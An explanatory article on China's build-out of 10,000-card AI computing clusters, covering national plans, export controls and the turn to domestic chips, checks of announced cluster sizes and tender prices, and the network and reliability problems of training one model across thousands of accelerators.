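# China's drive to build 10,000-card AI clusters

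## What is a 10,000-card cluster, and why did China want so many?

A 10,000-card cluster (万卡集群) is a group of 10,000 or more AI accelerators joined by a fast network so they can train one AI model together. A "card" is one accelerator, either a graphics processor (GPU) such as Nvidia's or a neural processor (NPU) such as Huawei's Ascend. Between 2023 and 2025, China's three state telecom operators, its cloud companies and many local governments raced to build these clusters, often with Chinese chips because US export controls had cut off the best American ones. The clusters sit in data centres built for AI, which China calls intelligent computing centres (智算中心), though most of these centres have far fewer than 10,000 cards.

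A 10,000-card cluster usually means one with more than 10,000 accelerator cards, though this is a convention rather than a strict standard. This usual definition appears in a translator's note to MIIT's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025), a call for research bids from the ministry that oversees the sector. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study of AI computing infrastructure by a research institute under the same ministry, uses a looser definition that also counts ordinary processors and network processors towards the total.

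### How 10,000 cards work as one machine

Ten thousand cards in one building form a cluster in this sense only if they work together. Training a single large model requires this because neither the model nor the data fits on one card. If 10,000 customers rent one card each, the cards hardly need to communicate.

A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, needs 2 terabytes just to store them as 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100, the standard training card when the Chinese race began, holds 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would fill 25 cards. The usual training method also stores a correction and some running averages for each parameter. That brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or roughly 200 cards, not counting working memory. Engineers therefore split the model across a few hundred cards, then make many copies of this arrangement and train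 each copy on a different share of the text. At 200 cards per copy, a 10,000-card cluster runs 50 copies at once.

In each training step, every copy of the model processes its batch of text and computes how each parameter should change. The copies then average their results over the network and apply the same update before the next step begins. Cards that hold parts of the same layer also exchange intermediate results many times within a step. In the standard method, every copy must wait for the others, so the slowest card or link limits the speed of the whole job, and one failed card can stop it.

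The network is the hard part of building a cluster. EvoKernel Specs' *NVIDIA A100 SXM4 80GB*, an entry in a database of chip specifications, lists a link of 600 gigabytes a second between the eight A100s inside one server, but only 200 gigabits, or 25 gigabytes, a second for each card's connection to other servers. If a builder buys 10,000 cards and economises on the links between servers, the cluster will work more like 1,250 separate machines than a single computer.

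### Units and number formats

Chinese announcements often give a cluster's size in computing power instead of cards. One PFLOPS is 10^15 arithmetic operations a second and one EFLOPS is 10^18, or 1,000 PFLOPS. The announced figure is nearly always a theoretical peak, which the owner calculates by multiplying the maximum speed the manufacturer states for one card by the number of cards.

That maximum depends on the number format. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits, FP16 in 16 and FP8 in 8. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip gets through them faster, and much of AI training tolerates the loss. The A100 peaks at 312 trillion FP16 operations a second, so for 10,000 of them:

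10,000 × 312 × 10^12 = 3.12 × 10^18 operations a second = 3.12 EFLOPS (FP16)

In ordinary FP32 arithmetic, the same card performs 19.5 trillion operations per second, a sixteenth as many, and the same cluster delivers about 0.2 EFLOPS. Newer chips can reach higher figures by using FP8. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis put 100,000 of Nvidia's later H100 cards at 99 EFLOPS in FP16 and 198 in FP8. An EFLOPS figure given without its number format can therefore be off by a factor of two or sixteen, even if it was reported honestly.

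Card counts are also an imperfect measure of computing power. On those figures, about 3,150 H100s match the peak performance of 10,000 A100s, so a cluster of 10,000 weak cards may be less powerful than a much smaller cluster of strong ones.

### Why 10,000?

The threshold came from a rule of thumb about Nvidia's A100 chips. In 2023, as Chinese companies rushed to answer ChatGPT, people in the industry repeated that developing large models required about 10,000 of them. By mid-2024, Liang's *Computing clusters with at least 10,000 GPUs become basic requirement* described clusters of that size as a basic requirement for Chinese language models, whose developers were then looking for ways to do without the A100.

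SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI spent about 2.15 × 10^25 operations on training GPT-4, using some 20,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, while CAICT puts it at 25,000 cards for 100 days. A single A100 running at its theoretical peak would need almost 2,200 years to do that many operations, and 10,000 would need 80 days. But no cluster runs at peak, and CAICT considers it a good result if 40 to 50% of a cluster's arithmetic capacity goes into the model itself. At 40%, 10,000 A100s would take about 200 days and 1,000 would take five and a half years. So 10,000 was roughly the smallest number with which a company could hope to repeat GPT-4 before the result was out of date.

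Nothing special happens at 10,000 cards. With 8,000, the same job takes 250 days. It probably helped that 10,000 is a single word in Chinese, 万. The slogans later moved to 100,000, or 十万, the next round number in everyday counting. CAICT also estimated that the computing needed to train the leading models was growing 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a cluster that was adequate in 2023 was small by 2025.

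CAICT also said that pretraining, in which a foundation model with 100 billion parameters or more learns from trillions of words, needs a high-end 10,000-card cluster with EFLOPS-class power. It considered a centre of around 100 PFLOPS enough for fine-tuning (adapting a finished model to a particular industry), training models in the ten-billion-parameter class or below, and inference (running a finished model for its users). About 320 A100 cards provide 100 PFLOPS.

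The institute estimates that 90% of training jobs are fine-tuning, even though pretraining takes 90 to 99% of the computing power used to make a large model. Only a handful of organisations pretrain foundation models, and they need very large clusters. Everyone else can work with a few hundred cards. Technical need therefore explains some of China's 10,000-card clusters, but policy better explains why provinces and cities raced to build them.

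### The national plans

Beijing launched the oldest of these policies, "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算), in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared. The programme was meant to move data processing from the crowded coast to the interior and had little to do with large models. Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022) describes eight national computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters, with four of the hubs in poorer regions such as Inner Mongolia. China Daily's *这项大工程正式全面启动了!* (2022) reports that four central bodies approved the programme: the state planning commission (NDRC), the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the energy administration.

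The hubs turned out to suit AI training, which uses a great deal of electricity and does not have to be near its users. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, argues that Beijing now also wants computing to use surplus wind and solar power. He points out that the largest data-centre clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, among the regions where the most wind and solar power is wasted. His evidence is a map and a change of wording in the June 2026 energy plan, so the motive is an inference, though a reasonable one.

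In October 2023, six central bodies, including the industry ministry and the central bank, then set numerical targets in MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023). They aimed to increase total national computing power from 220 EFLOPS in 2023 to more than 300 in 2025, the share of AI computing from 25% to 35%, and the number of intelligent computing centres from 30 to 50. Thirty-five per cent of 300 EFLOPS is 105 EFLOPS of AI computing.

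The plan's glossary defines an EFLOPS without naming a number format, but equates one EFLOPS with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. That machine peaks at roughly 100 PFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic and twice that in 32-bit, so the comparison works only if the plan measures EFLOPS in FP32. The plan also set no target for the size of a single cluster. Its targets were for EFLOPS and the number of centres, and a city could add to both with a few hundred cards.

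Later, the government began to focus on large clusters specifically. In the February 2025 call for bids, MIIT asked companies and institutes for a software platform that could, by 2026, keep a training job stable for at least 30 days in a 10,000-card environment, with at least 95% of the time going to effective training. Such stability was probably not yet standard, since ministries don't usually run contests for technology that already works everywhere. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster technical breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" AI clusters and their construction.

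On 7 September 2026 the ministry published *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), its plan for the information and communications industry up to 2030. It sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of AI computing in 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025, or about 44% growth a year. It also calls for the "orderly" (有序) deployment of clusters of 10,000 cards, 100,000 cards and more, and for greater efforts to adapt computing facilities to domestic chips. "Orderly" is a planners' term, and it suggests that the ministry wanted a say in the pace after a rush lasting several years.

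The 9,800 EFLOPS figure again comes without a number format. It equals the peak of 9.9 million H100s if the planners mean FP16, or half as many if they mean FP8. The 2023 plan's 105 EFLOPS can't be reliably compared with the new plan's base of 1,590 either, because the two figures may well be in different units. Over the same five years, the ministry expects total investment in information infrastructure of 3.8 trillion yuan, barely more than the 3.7 trillion of the previous five. A sixfold rise in AI computing would then have to come from cheaper chips, from money that used to go into phone networks, or from investors not included in the total.

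### Local subsidies and vouchers

Much of the push came from local governments. The 2023 plan encouraged them to support computing projects with subsidies, loans and guarantees, and to make computing cheaper for small companies and research institutes. Construction subsidies lower the cost of building a new centre. Some cities also issue compute vouchers (算力券), which cover part of the bill when a local company rents computing power.

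Sichuan province's trial measures of August 2026, summarized alongside Securities Times' *工信部：加快全国一体化算力网建设 有序部署万卡、十万卡及以上智算集群*, support building clusters of 10,000 or more cards in two zones, one on the Chengdu plain and one in the province's hydropower-rich west. The measures direct officials to court the telecom operators and leading model companies, and let them combine fiscal money, finance and green electricity to attract large projects. The measures came after the main drive, but they use the same method by which Chinese provinces compete for factories.

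A Reuters review of government tenders found that AI data-centre projects had drawn more than $100 billion of state funding since 2021, and that most data centres in China had received some (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). This funding gave Beijing influence over which chips the data centres used.

### Export controls and the turn to domestic chips

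In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 cards to China. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that kept most of the arithmetic speed but had slower links between cards, which is a handicap especially in a large cluster. A second round of rules blocked those versions too in October 2023, nine days after the date on the six-body action plan. Anyone trying to meet the plan's targets had to use stockpiled or smuggled Nvidia cards, weaker cards that were still permitted, or Chinese cards.

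Many buyers chose Chinese chips well before anyone ordered them to. According to figures from the market researcher IDC, cited by CAICT, domestic chips made up 30% of the accelerators sold in China in 2024, more than 820,000 out of about 2.7 million, up from 15% a year earlier. Official policy at that stage only encouraged the use of domestic chips. In 2023 MIIT and its partners had asked only for "secure and trustworthy" hardware and a gradual move to "independently controllable" (自主可控) technology.

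In the autumn of 2025, China moved from encouraging the use of domestic AI chips to requiring it in some data centres. Two sources told Reuters that new data centres with any state funding had to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel their orders, and regulators would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The sources did not identify the regulators, and it was unclear whether the guidance applied nationwide or only in some provinces. Constantin (2026) reported in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* that by June 2026 officials were drafting plans for a national data-centre network to run on 80% domestic technology.

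Both governments have kept tightening their restrictions since. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent received a first limited delivery of Nvidia's H200 that August, but each had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* that by November Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China and Beijing was holding back approval for some 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. New US rules also barred data centres outside the United States from selling significant computing power to Chinese clients without a licence. One analyst estimated that such overseas capacity made up about 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms.

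It is harder to establish how complete the switch has been. Nvidia said in late 2025 that its share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% in 2022 to zero. An analyst at Hutong Research, quoted by Kok and colleagues, put its share at 55% for 2025 as a whole. Part of the gap may arise because Nvidia was describing its position at that moment, while the analyst was covering a full year's sales. But Chinese builders were still planning to use Nvidia chips. In November 2026 Reuters identified more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects designed around Nvidia's restricted processors, from coastal technology hubs to remote western provinces (review carried in AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects*, 2026).

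## Who built the clusters, and what do the announced figures mean?

China had 42 clusters of 10,000 cards or more at the end of 2025, according to the annual report of the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy. *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二* (赵, 2026) summarised the report for People's Daily Online. *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (Global Times, 2026) reports that an industry ministry official had already given the same number in January.

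Forty-two such clusters hold at least 420,000 cards, and probably many more, since several known ones are two or three times the minimum size. Even double that total, 840,000, would be less than a third of the 2.7 million accelerators sold in China in 2024, so most of the country's AI cards are evidently in smaller installations.

Neither account of the 42 clusters lists the sites or separates those with Nvidia cards from those with Chinese ones. Anyone who wants an inventory has to compile one from company announcements, tenders and local newspapers. This information is uneven and comes mostly from the clusters' owners.

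### The best-documented clusters

The telecom operators have published the most. On 22 March 2024, China Telecom opened a cluster at Lingang, on the edge of Shanghai, in a public computing centre with 15,000 cards. China Telecom's *全国首个国产单池万卡液冷算力集群正式启用* (2024) describes at least 10,000 Chinese cards in a "single pool", meaning one fast network joins them all, but gives neither the chip model nor a peak speed. The company's chairman said in a speech that it had six domestic 10,000-card clusters by December 2026, according to IT之家's *中国电信柯瑞文：坚持“国芯训国模”，将适度超前算力建设* (2026). One of the six is probably the cluster near Hong Kong and Guangzhou that state television showed in August 2026, in 央视新闻's *首个全国产10万卡AI超集群投用 全国算力“一张网”加速成形* (2026).

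China Mobile's best-known site is at Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia. *一个万卡智算集群构建“超级大脑”* (郭, 2026) reports that it has about 20,000 cards from several makers. Its peak performance is hard to check from outside without knowing how many cards of each kind it has. *中国移动人工智能超节点设备集采，规模为3840卡* (九九, 2026) reports that China Mobile invited bids in July 2026 for about 3,840 more cards, some of them for Hohhot.

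Less public information is available about China Unicom, the smallest of the three operators. In July 2026, its green-power computing subsidiary in Qinghai province invited bids for a 256-node cluster in the city of Xining. *总预算约17.58亿元 青海联通绿电智算启动4608PFLOPS算力服务招标* (颜, 2026) puts the cluster's computing power at 4,608 PFLOPS. The project is large, but it almost certainly has fewer than 10,000 cards.

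Among the cloud companies, Baidu announced in April 2025 that it had switched on a cluster of 30,000 of its own Kunlun P800 chips. Alibaba has deployed its self-designed AL128 machine at scale, according to brokers' research cited in 中财网's *超节点招标密集落地 行业放量拐点确立* (2026), which gives no card count. A Chinese engineering paper, *云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践* (2024), describes tests on a cluster of 18,432 domestic NPUs, but its abstract does not name the operator.

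| Owner and place | Opened | Cards | Chip | Claimed peak | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, Lingang (Shanghai) | March 2024 | 10,000 or more, in a 15,000-card centre | Chinese, model unknown | Unknown | Operating |
| China Mobile, Hohhot | 2024 | About 20,000 | Several makers | Unknown | Operating, expanding |
| Unnamed owner | By December 2024 | 18,432 | Chinese NPUs | Unknown | Tested; present status unknown |
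| Baidu, place unknown | April 2025 | 30,000 | Kunlun P800 | Unknown | Operating, according to Baidu |
| City project, Shenzhen | 2025 and March 2026 | About 14,000 (disputable, see below) | Ascend 910C | 14,000 PFLOPS | Operating |
| China Telecom, Greater Bay Area | By August 2026 | 10,000 or more | Chinese, model unknown | Unknown | Operating |
| Sugon, Zhengzhou | July 2026 | 100,000 | Chinese, model unknown | About 50 EFLOPS (inferred below) | Operating, according to Sugon |
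| China Unicom, Xining | Not yet | Probably a few thousand | Unknown | 4,608 PFLOPS | Announced (tender of July 2026) |

The last three rows and most of Shenzhen's capacity date from after the official count, so the table includes at most four or five of the 42 clusters.

### Testing a claimed size

A reader can check many of these announcements by dividing the cluster's claimed peak performance by its number of cards and comparing the result with the peak of one card. The Shenzhen cluster is a good example because its owners published a peak, a rough card count and a chip model. Its second phase started up on 26 March 2026 and has 11,000 PFLOPS from a system described as "10,000-card level". An earlier phase provided another 3,000 PFLOPS.

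11,000 PFLOPS ÷ 10,000 cards = 1.1 PFLOPS per card

EvoKernel Specs' *昇腾 910C*, an entry in an unofficial chip database, lists the Ascend 910C at 0.8 PFLOPS in FP16 and labels the figure a manufacturer's claim. Ten thousand of these chips would give 8,000 PFLOPS, which doesn't match the announcement.

The simplest explanation is that the new phase has more than 10,000 cards, since "10,000-card level" describes a class of machine. At 0.8 PFLOPS per card, reaching 11,000 PFLOPS would take 13,750 cards. DIGITIMES Asia's *Shenzhen launches China's first full-stack domestic 14,000P AI cluster* reports roughly 14,000 cards, which is close to that number, but it appears to count them across both phases. The full 14,000 PFLOPS would take 17,500 cards at 0.8 PFLOPS each, and 14,000 cards could reach it only at 1.0 PFLOPS each. Perhaps all 14,000 cards are in the new phase, or perhaps someone assumed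 that one card equals one PFLOPS.

A different number format does little to explain the 11,000 PFLOPS figure. The 910C does not support FP8, according to the same database. In INT8, an 8-bit format for whole numbers, it reaches 1.6 thousand trillion operations a second. At that rate, 11,000 PFLOPS would need only 6,875 cards, too few for a 10,000-card cluster. The owners may also have counted other processors or used a higher peak speed for the chip than the database does.

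Peak figures also overstate the 910C's speed. Its peak FP16 speed is about 80% of an H100's, but the AI company DeepSeek, quoted by Digital Today, estimates about 60%.

A second claim fails by a much wider margin. TechNode reported that China Mobile's Guangdong subsidiary had won a contract worth 155 million yuan to build a computing platform with Ascend 910C cards and a performance of 160 exaFLOPS in FP16. At 0.8 PFLOPS a card:

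160,000 PFLOPS ÷ 0.8 = 200,000 cards

155 million yuan ÷ 200,000 cards = 775 yuan per card

At the reported 160 EFLOPS, the platform would need 200,000 cards at 775 yuan each, storage included, and this single provincial contract would hold about 6% of China's AI computing. At 160 PFLOPS, it would need 200 cards at 775,000 yuan each, including storage and software, which is close to what China Mobile itself paid for larger systems later in 2026. Someone most likely wrote "exa" for "peta" between the tender and TechNode's English summary, which credits the Chinese site TechWeb.

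Another public tender supports that reading. The Guangxi regional government's *广西壮族自治区信息中心智能算力服务采购* (2026) budgets 41.94 million yuan for the use of at least 354 PFLOPS in FP16, or about 118,000 yuan per PFLOPS. The Guangdong contract comes to 970,000 yuan per PFLOPS if the unit is peta and 970 yuan if it is exa. Guangxi is paying for a service and Guangdong's customer for a complete platform, so it is believable that the Guangdong price is eight times higher, but not that it is 120 times lower.

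The same kind of division can suggest which chip a buyer has in mind. China Unicom's Xining tender is for 4,608 PFLOPS from 256 nodes, or 18 PFLOPS per node. Eight of Nvidia's B200 cards, which US rules bar from China, have exactly that combined FP16 peak. This does not prove that the buyer wants B200s, because a node with more cards of a weaker type could also reach 18 PFLOPS. But B200s would fit with the Reuters finding that remote western provinces were among the places planning around restricted Nvidia processors.

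### Who was first?

Chinese owners have announced a "first" domestic 10,000-card cluster several times, so the qualifiers in each claim matter. In January 2024 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization reported that work had started on one (*China's first domestic liquid-cooled 10,000-card computing power cluster started construction*, 2024). Two months later China Telecom called Lingang the first domestic, single-pool, liquid-cooled 10,000-card cluster to enter formal operation. The two announcements probably concern the same project, since China Telecom dates its investment at Lingang to the start of that year. If so, the builders were presumably installing equipment in an existing hall, because two months is very little time to build a data centre.

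In March 2026 the Shenzhen Special Zone Daily, as quoted by Global Times, called Shenzhen's cluster the first at the 10,000-card level to be "full-stack domestically controlled" and the first to use the 910C. "Full-stack" means the claim covers the rest of the system as well as the AI chips. DIGITIMES Asia lists Chinese suppliers for the ordinary processors, memory, network, power supply, cooling and scheduling software, but cautions that some of the detail reads more like an engineering briefing than a verified disclosure.

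Both claims can be true, because an earlier cluster could have had Chinese AI cards and foreign parts elsewhere. But in 2024 China Telecom also described Lingang as "full-stack" and "independently controllable" (全栈能力自主可控), apparently referring to its cloud software. Neither owner has published a complete enough parts list to settle the matter. The claim of a first 910C cluster is narrower and easier to believe.

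Translated reports tend to drop the qualifiers. Digital Today, following the South China Morning Post, described the Shenzhen cluster as China's first large-scale cluster built on domestic chips. If China Telecom's account of Lingang is accurate, that description is wrong, because Lingang came two years earlier.

### National capacity

The National Data Administration put China's AI computing capacity at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025 and, unusually, specified that the figure was for FP16. The industry ministry's plan for 2030 starts from the same figure, so its target of 9,800 EFLOPS is presumably for FP16 too.

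China's intelligent computing capacity had reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. An industry ministry official gave the figure at a State Council Information Office press conference, which 周 and 赵 (2026) covered for Xinhua in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*. They don't state the number format, but the figure is in line with the others. 央视新闻 gives 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026, up 177% in a year. The two growth rates imply about 790 EFLOPS in June 2025 and 1,050 that September.

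Capacity in this series rose by about 540 EFLOPS in the last three months of 2025, which looks oddly high given that it rose by only 595 in the following six. Owners may have rushed to finish projects before the end of a five-year plan, or officials may have started to count facilities they had previously missed.

China probably beat the 2023 plan's target of 105 EFLOPS for 2025, but by how much depends on a mixture of chips that nobody has published. The 2025 total of 1,590 EFLOPS is about fifteen times the target, mostly because it is measured in FP16, while the plan apparently counted in FP32. An A100 is only a sixteenth as fast in FP32 as in FP16. If every card in China had that ratio, the country would have ended 2025 with about 99 EFLOPS in FP32, just short of the target, and reached 162 by September 2026. Other chips lose less speed in FP32. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market,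 is about three and a half times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, and if every card had that ratio, the 2025 total would be more than 450 EFLOPS in FP32.

The 2030 target looks easy by comparison. Meeting it requires growth of about 37% a year from September 2026, and at the recent rate China would pass it in the first half of 2028.

The 42 clusters contain at least 420,000 cards. If all of these were 910Cs, they would supply 336 EFLOPS, about a fifth of the national total for 2025. Twice as many would still supply less than half of that total.

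### What the operators are spending

The operators' tenders show card prices most clearly. China Mobile's main AI purchase of 2024 covered 7,994 servers, or about 64,000 cards at the usual eight to a server. By 2026 it was buying supernodes, which connect many cards through a much faster internal link than the ordinary cluster network. In September it invited bids for a first batch of "new-generation" (新一代) supernodes, with 20,480 cards, 448 network switches and 82 sets of storage. According to 智东西's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026), five Chinese manufacturers shared the order for a total of 11.6 to 11.7 billion yuan, or roughly 570,000 yuan a card.

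One of the five, a subsidiary of the camera maker Dahua, disclosed a figure of 2.63 billion yuan for its 4,096 cards, or 642,000 yuan each. This differs from the other figure by almost exactly China's 13% value-added tax, so each is evidence for the other.

Cards for the Hohhot expansion and a related purchase were much cheaper. 快科技's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026) reports 3.35 billion yuan for more than 10,000 Ascend cards, or at most 335,000 yuan each. The buyer may have chosen an older chip or needed less supporting equipment. Either way, a budget alone gives an estimate of the number of cards only to within a factor of two.

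Much larger tenders followed in November 2026:

- On 16 November China Telecom invited bids for supernode clusters with a ceiling of 25.788 billion yuan, tax included, under a contract that runs to the end of 2027. 中金在线's *和众汇富研究手记：258亿电信超节点集采落地* (2026) relays a trade publication's view that this was the largest single supernode purchase by any operator. At the price Dahua disclosed, the money would buy about 40,000 cards.
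- On 20 November China Mobile invited bids for another 52,160 cards, which brings its two batches to about 72,600, as 程 (2026), in *运营商智算集采放量 超节点产业链加速扩容*, calculated.

Investors' sites value the second China Mobile batch at about 30 billion yuan, which would have broken China Telecom's record within four days. 东方财富网's *超节点招标密集落地 两大运营商超550亿元算力集采来袭* (2026) puts the two companies' November tenders at more than 55 billion yuan. But brokers based these estimates on the price of China Mobile's first batch, so the estimates are not independent evidence of what a card now costs. A ceiling is also only the most a buyer will accept, and neither sum had yet resulted in installed cards.

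智东西 counts a June 2026 China Telecom order among the operators' AI investments. The order was for 40,000 "high-performance servers" at about 11.5 billion yuan, or less than 290,000 yuan per server. That is half the price of a single supernode card, so most of the servers are probably ordinary machines rather than AI hardware.

China Mobile plans to invest more than 100 billion yuan in computing in 2027, as part of total purchases of more than 500 billion yuan, which also include phones and other devices, according to 财联社's *2027年中国移动计划算力投资逾1000亿元* (2026). The company's chairman said its computing capacity would double in each of the next two years and that it would have seven gigawatt-scale parks. If the company spent all 100 billion yuan on supernodes at the price of the first batch, it would get about 175,000 cards. The actual number will be lower because some of the money will go to buildings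 and power.

An official at the state planning commission's information centre, interviewed by 央视新闻, expects 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in the national computing network by 2030, mostly from non-government investors. The industry ministry's figure for all information infrastructure over the same years is lower, at 3.8 trillion, so the two bodies must be counting different things.

### The first 100,000-card system

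Sugon, a supercomputer maker also known as Dawning Information Industry, built the largest Chinese system of 2026. It put a 30,000-card installation into trial operation in early February, according to a weekly bulletin from a national engineering centre, *网信产业动态周报* (2026). On 10 July the company announced that a 100,000-card system, the Dawning 8000, was complete and in use. *我国全国产十万卡AI超集群落成*, a Xinhua report by 毛 and 梁 (2026), describes the system's chips, computers, storage and network as Chinese-designed. The Dawning 8000 is in Zhengzhou, in central China, and is used for scientific simulation as well as AI.

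Sugon's announcement gave no peak in FLOPS, but an engineer at the site told state television that the machine can do as much in one second as all of humanity could in 200 years of continuous calculation. If each of 8 billion people does one calculation a second, that is about 5 × 10^19 operations, which would put the machine at 50 EFLOPS. Each of its 100,000 cards would then provide 0.5 PFLOPS, which is plausible for a Chinese card in FP16, though the engineer didn't name a format. If the figure is for FP16, the system has the same peak as about 50,000 H100s or 63,000 Ascend 910Cs and accounts for 2% of China's AI computing.

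At the Shanghai AI conference that month, almost every large computing vendor showed a supernode, including Sugon's rivals Huawei and Lenovo, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). Sugon has begun work on a second 100,000-card system with a Beijing institute that applies AI to science.

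## Can 10,000 domestic chips train one model?

Ten thousand domestic chips can probably train one model. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan released a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that it said it had trained on about 50,000 Chinese chips, but it has published little about how the run went. Better-documented training runs on Chinese cards used between 6,000 and 8,192 of them.

### One training step

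*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes how Huawei trained a model with 135 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend cards, eight to a server. Huawei divided the model into eight consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and split each stage across the eight cards of one server. Each copy of the model therefore filled 64 cards, and the cluster held 128 copies.

For most of the run, each step covered 2,048 stretches of text, or 16 for each copy. These pass through the stages as on an assembly line, so the last stages wait at the start of a step and the first ones wait at the end. With p stages and n pieces of work, the idle share is:

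(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n) = 7 ÷ (7 + 16) = 30%

Huawei cut the idle share to 6.8% by giving each card six small groups of layers from different parts of the model, so that work reaches every card sooner. Without this arrangement, doubling the cluster while keeping the same batch would leave each copy of the model with eight pieces of the batch and raise the idle share to 47%, even if every part of the cluster worked perfectly.

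The copies then combine their results in an operation called an all-reduce. In the common ring version, each card passes part of its results to a neighbour, which adds its own and passes the sum on, until every card has the total. Each Pangu Ultra card held about 2.1 billion parameters, or 4.2 gigabytes of results at 16 bits each. Each card has to send almost twice that, which takes about a third of a second over a link of 25 gigabytes a second. If one link in the ring runs at half speed, the whole operation takes twice as long.

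Small delays also matter more in a large cluster. If each server is late in one step out of a thousand, at least one server will be late in 6% of steps in a 64-server cluster and 64% of steps in a 1,024-server cluster. China Telecom's engineers saw a similar effect while training their Xing 4 model on Ascend 910Cs. When they stopped background tasks from competing with the training program for the servers' CPUs, training speed rose by 1–2% on 512 cards and by 5–10% on 8,192, according to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026).

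### Uneven traffic on the network

Training clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server write into another's memory without involving the other's operating system. Huawei's Pangu Ultra cluster ran RDMA over Ethernet, the usual networking technology in data centres.

Ethernet can spread training traffic unevenly across the network. Two servers usually have several equally good paths between them, and a switch picks one by a fixed calculation on the addresses in each packet. All packets of one connection therefore take the same path and arrive in order, which ordinary RDMA hardware relies on. This works well for the thousands of small connections in web traffic, but training produces a few very large ones that start at the same moment. If eight of them choose at random among eight paths, the chance that each gets its own path is 8! ÷ 8^8, or 0.24%. Otherwise, at least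 two share a path while another is unused, and every card waits for the slower connections.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Cloud-based intelligent computing center ten-thousand card cluster innovation and practice*, tackled this on a cluster of 18,432 Chinese NPUs. The researchers all work for China Mobile or its subsidiaries, so the operator probably owns the cluster. They built the network as several parallel planes and changed how it distributes traffic, which brought the load-balancing error between links below 10%. The all-reduce reached more than 35 gigabytes a second. That is faster than the 25-gigabyte link of a Pangu Ultra card, but possible if the cards in each server first add up their results among themselves and each sends only a share. Changing the storage protocol also halved the time to reload a model from a checkpoint, the saved copy from which a job restarts after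 a failure.

These results cover the network and the storage. The abstract gives no MFU (the share of peak arithmetic that goes into the model itself), no failure rate and no number of cards for the largest training job. Reaching 35 gigabytes a second in an all-reduce is much easier among 1,000 cards than among 18,000. *云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践* concludes that the cluster can handle models with hundreds of billions of parameters. For trillion-parameter models, its Chinese abstract says only that the cluster could support them in future (未来), a qualification missing from the English version.

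*Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) also mentions reducing such collisions on a Shanghai cluster where China Telecom used up to about 8,000 Ascend NPUs.

China Mobile has designed a more thorough remedy called GSE (全调度以太网, globally scheduled Ethernet). It splits traffic into equal blocks and spreads them over every available path. Senders transmit only when the receiver has room, and the receiver puts the blocks back in order. A companion design, OISA (全向智感互联), covers the shorter, faster links between cards in one server or supernode. China Mobile wants several makers to adopt both, which would help a company that buys cards of different brands.

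### Failures and restarts

China Mobile says its longest uninterrupted training run at Hohhot, a site with about 20,000 cards, lasted 22 days, according to 郭. By comparison, Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours, when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100s in 2024. Meta had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance. At Meta's overall rate, a 22-day run would have about 190 interruptions.

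Job size could explain much of the gap. The Hohhot figure doesn't include the number of cards in the job, and the site mixes brands, which makes it harder to run a single job across all of it. At Meta's interruption rate per card, a job that averaged one interruption every 22 days would have only 86 cards. But China Mobile reported its longest run, which is partly luck, so the job could also have used a few hundred cards.

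China Mobile may also not count automatic restarts as interruptions. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has automated most of its recoveries. The system watches for faults, removes suspect servers and brings in spares that are already running. A job on 1,024 servers needs only four spares to cover 99% of cases. If an operator counts only the stops that need an engineer, a run with dozens of restarts can look uninterrupted.

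Better hardware alone is unlikely to explain how a 10,000-card job could average one interruption in 22 days. The cards and everything around them would have to fail about a hundredth as often as Meta's.

ByteDance's record is a more recent comparison than Meta's. On a cluster of 9,600 Nvidia GPUs, the company logged 175 incidents in a three-month job, or one every 12 hours. A one-month job had 125, or one every six hours. The second job trained a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token (a word fragment) through only a few of its many sub-networks. Such models need more custom code, which brings more bugs and more deliberate restarts. Over 22 days, the two rates would give about 43 and 92 incidents. Even so, up to 97% of the elapsed time went into productive training.

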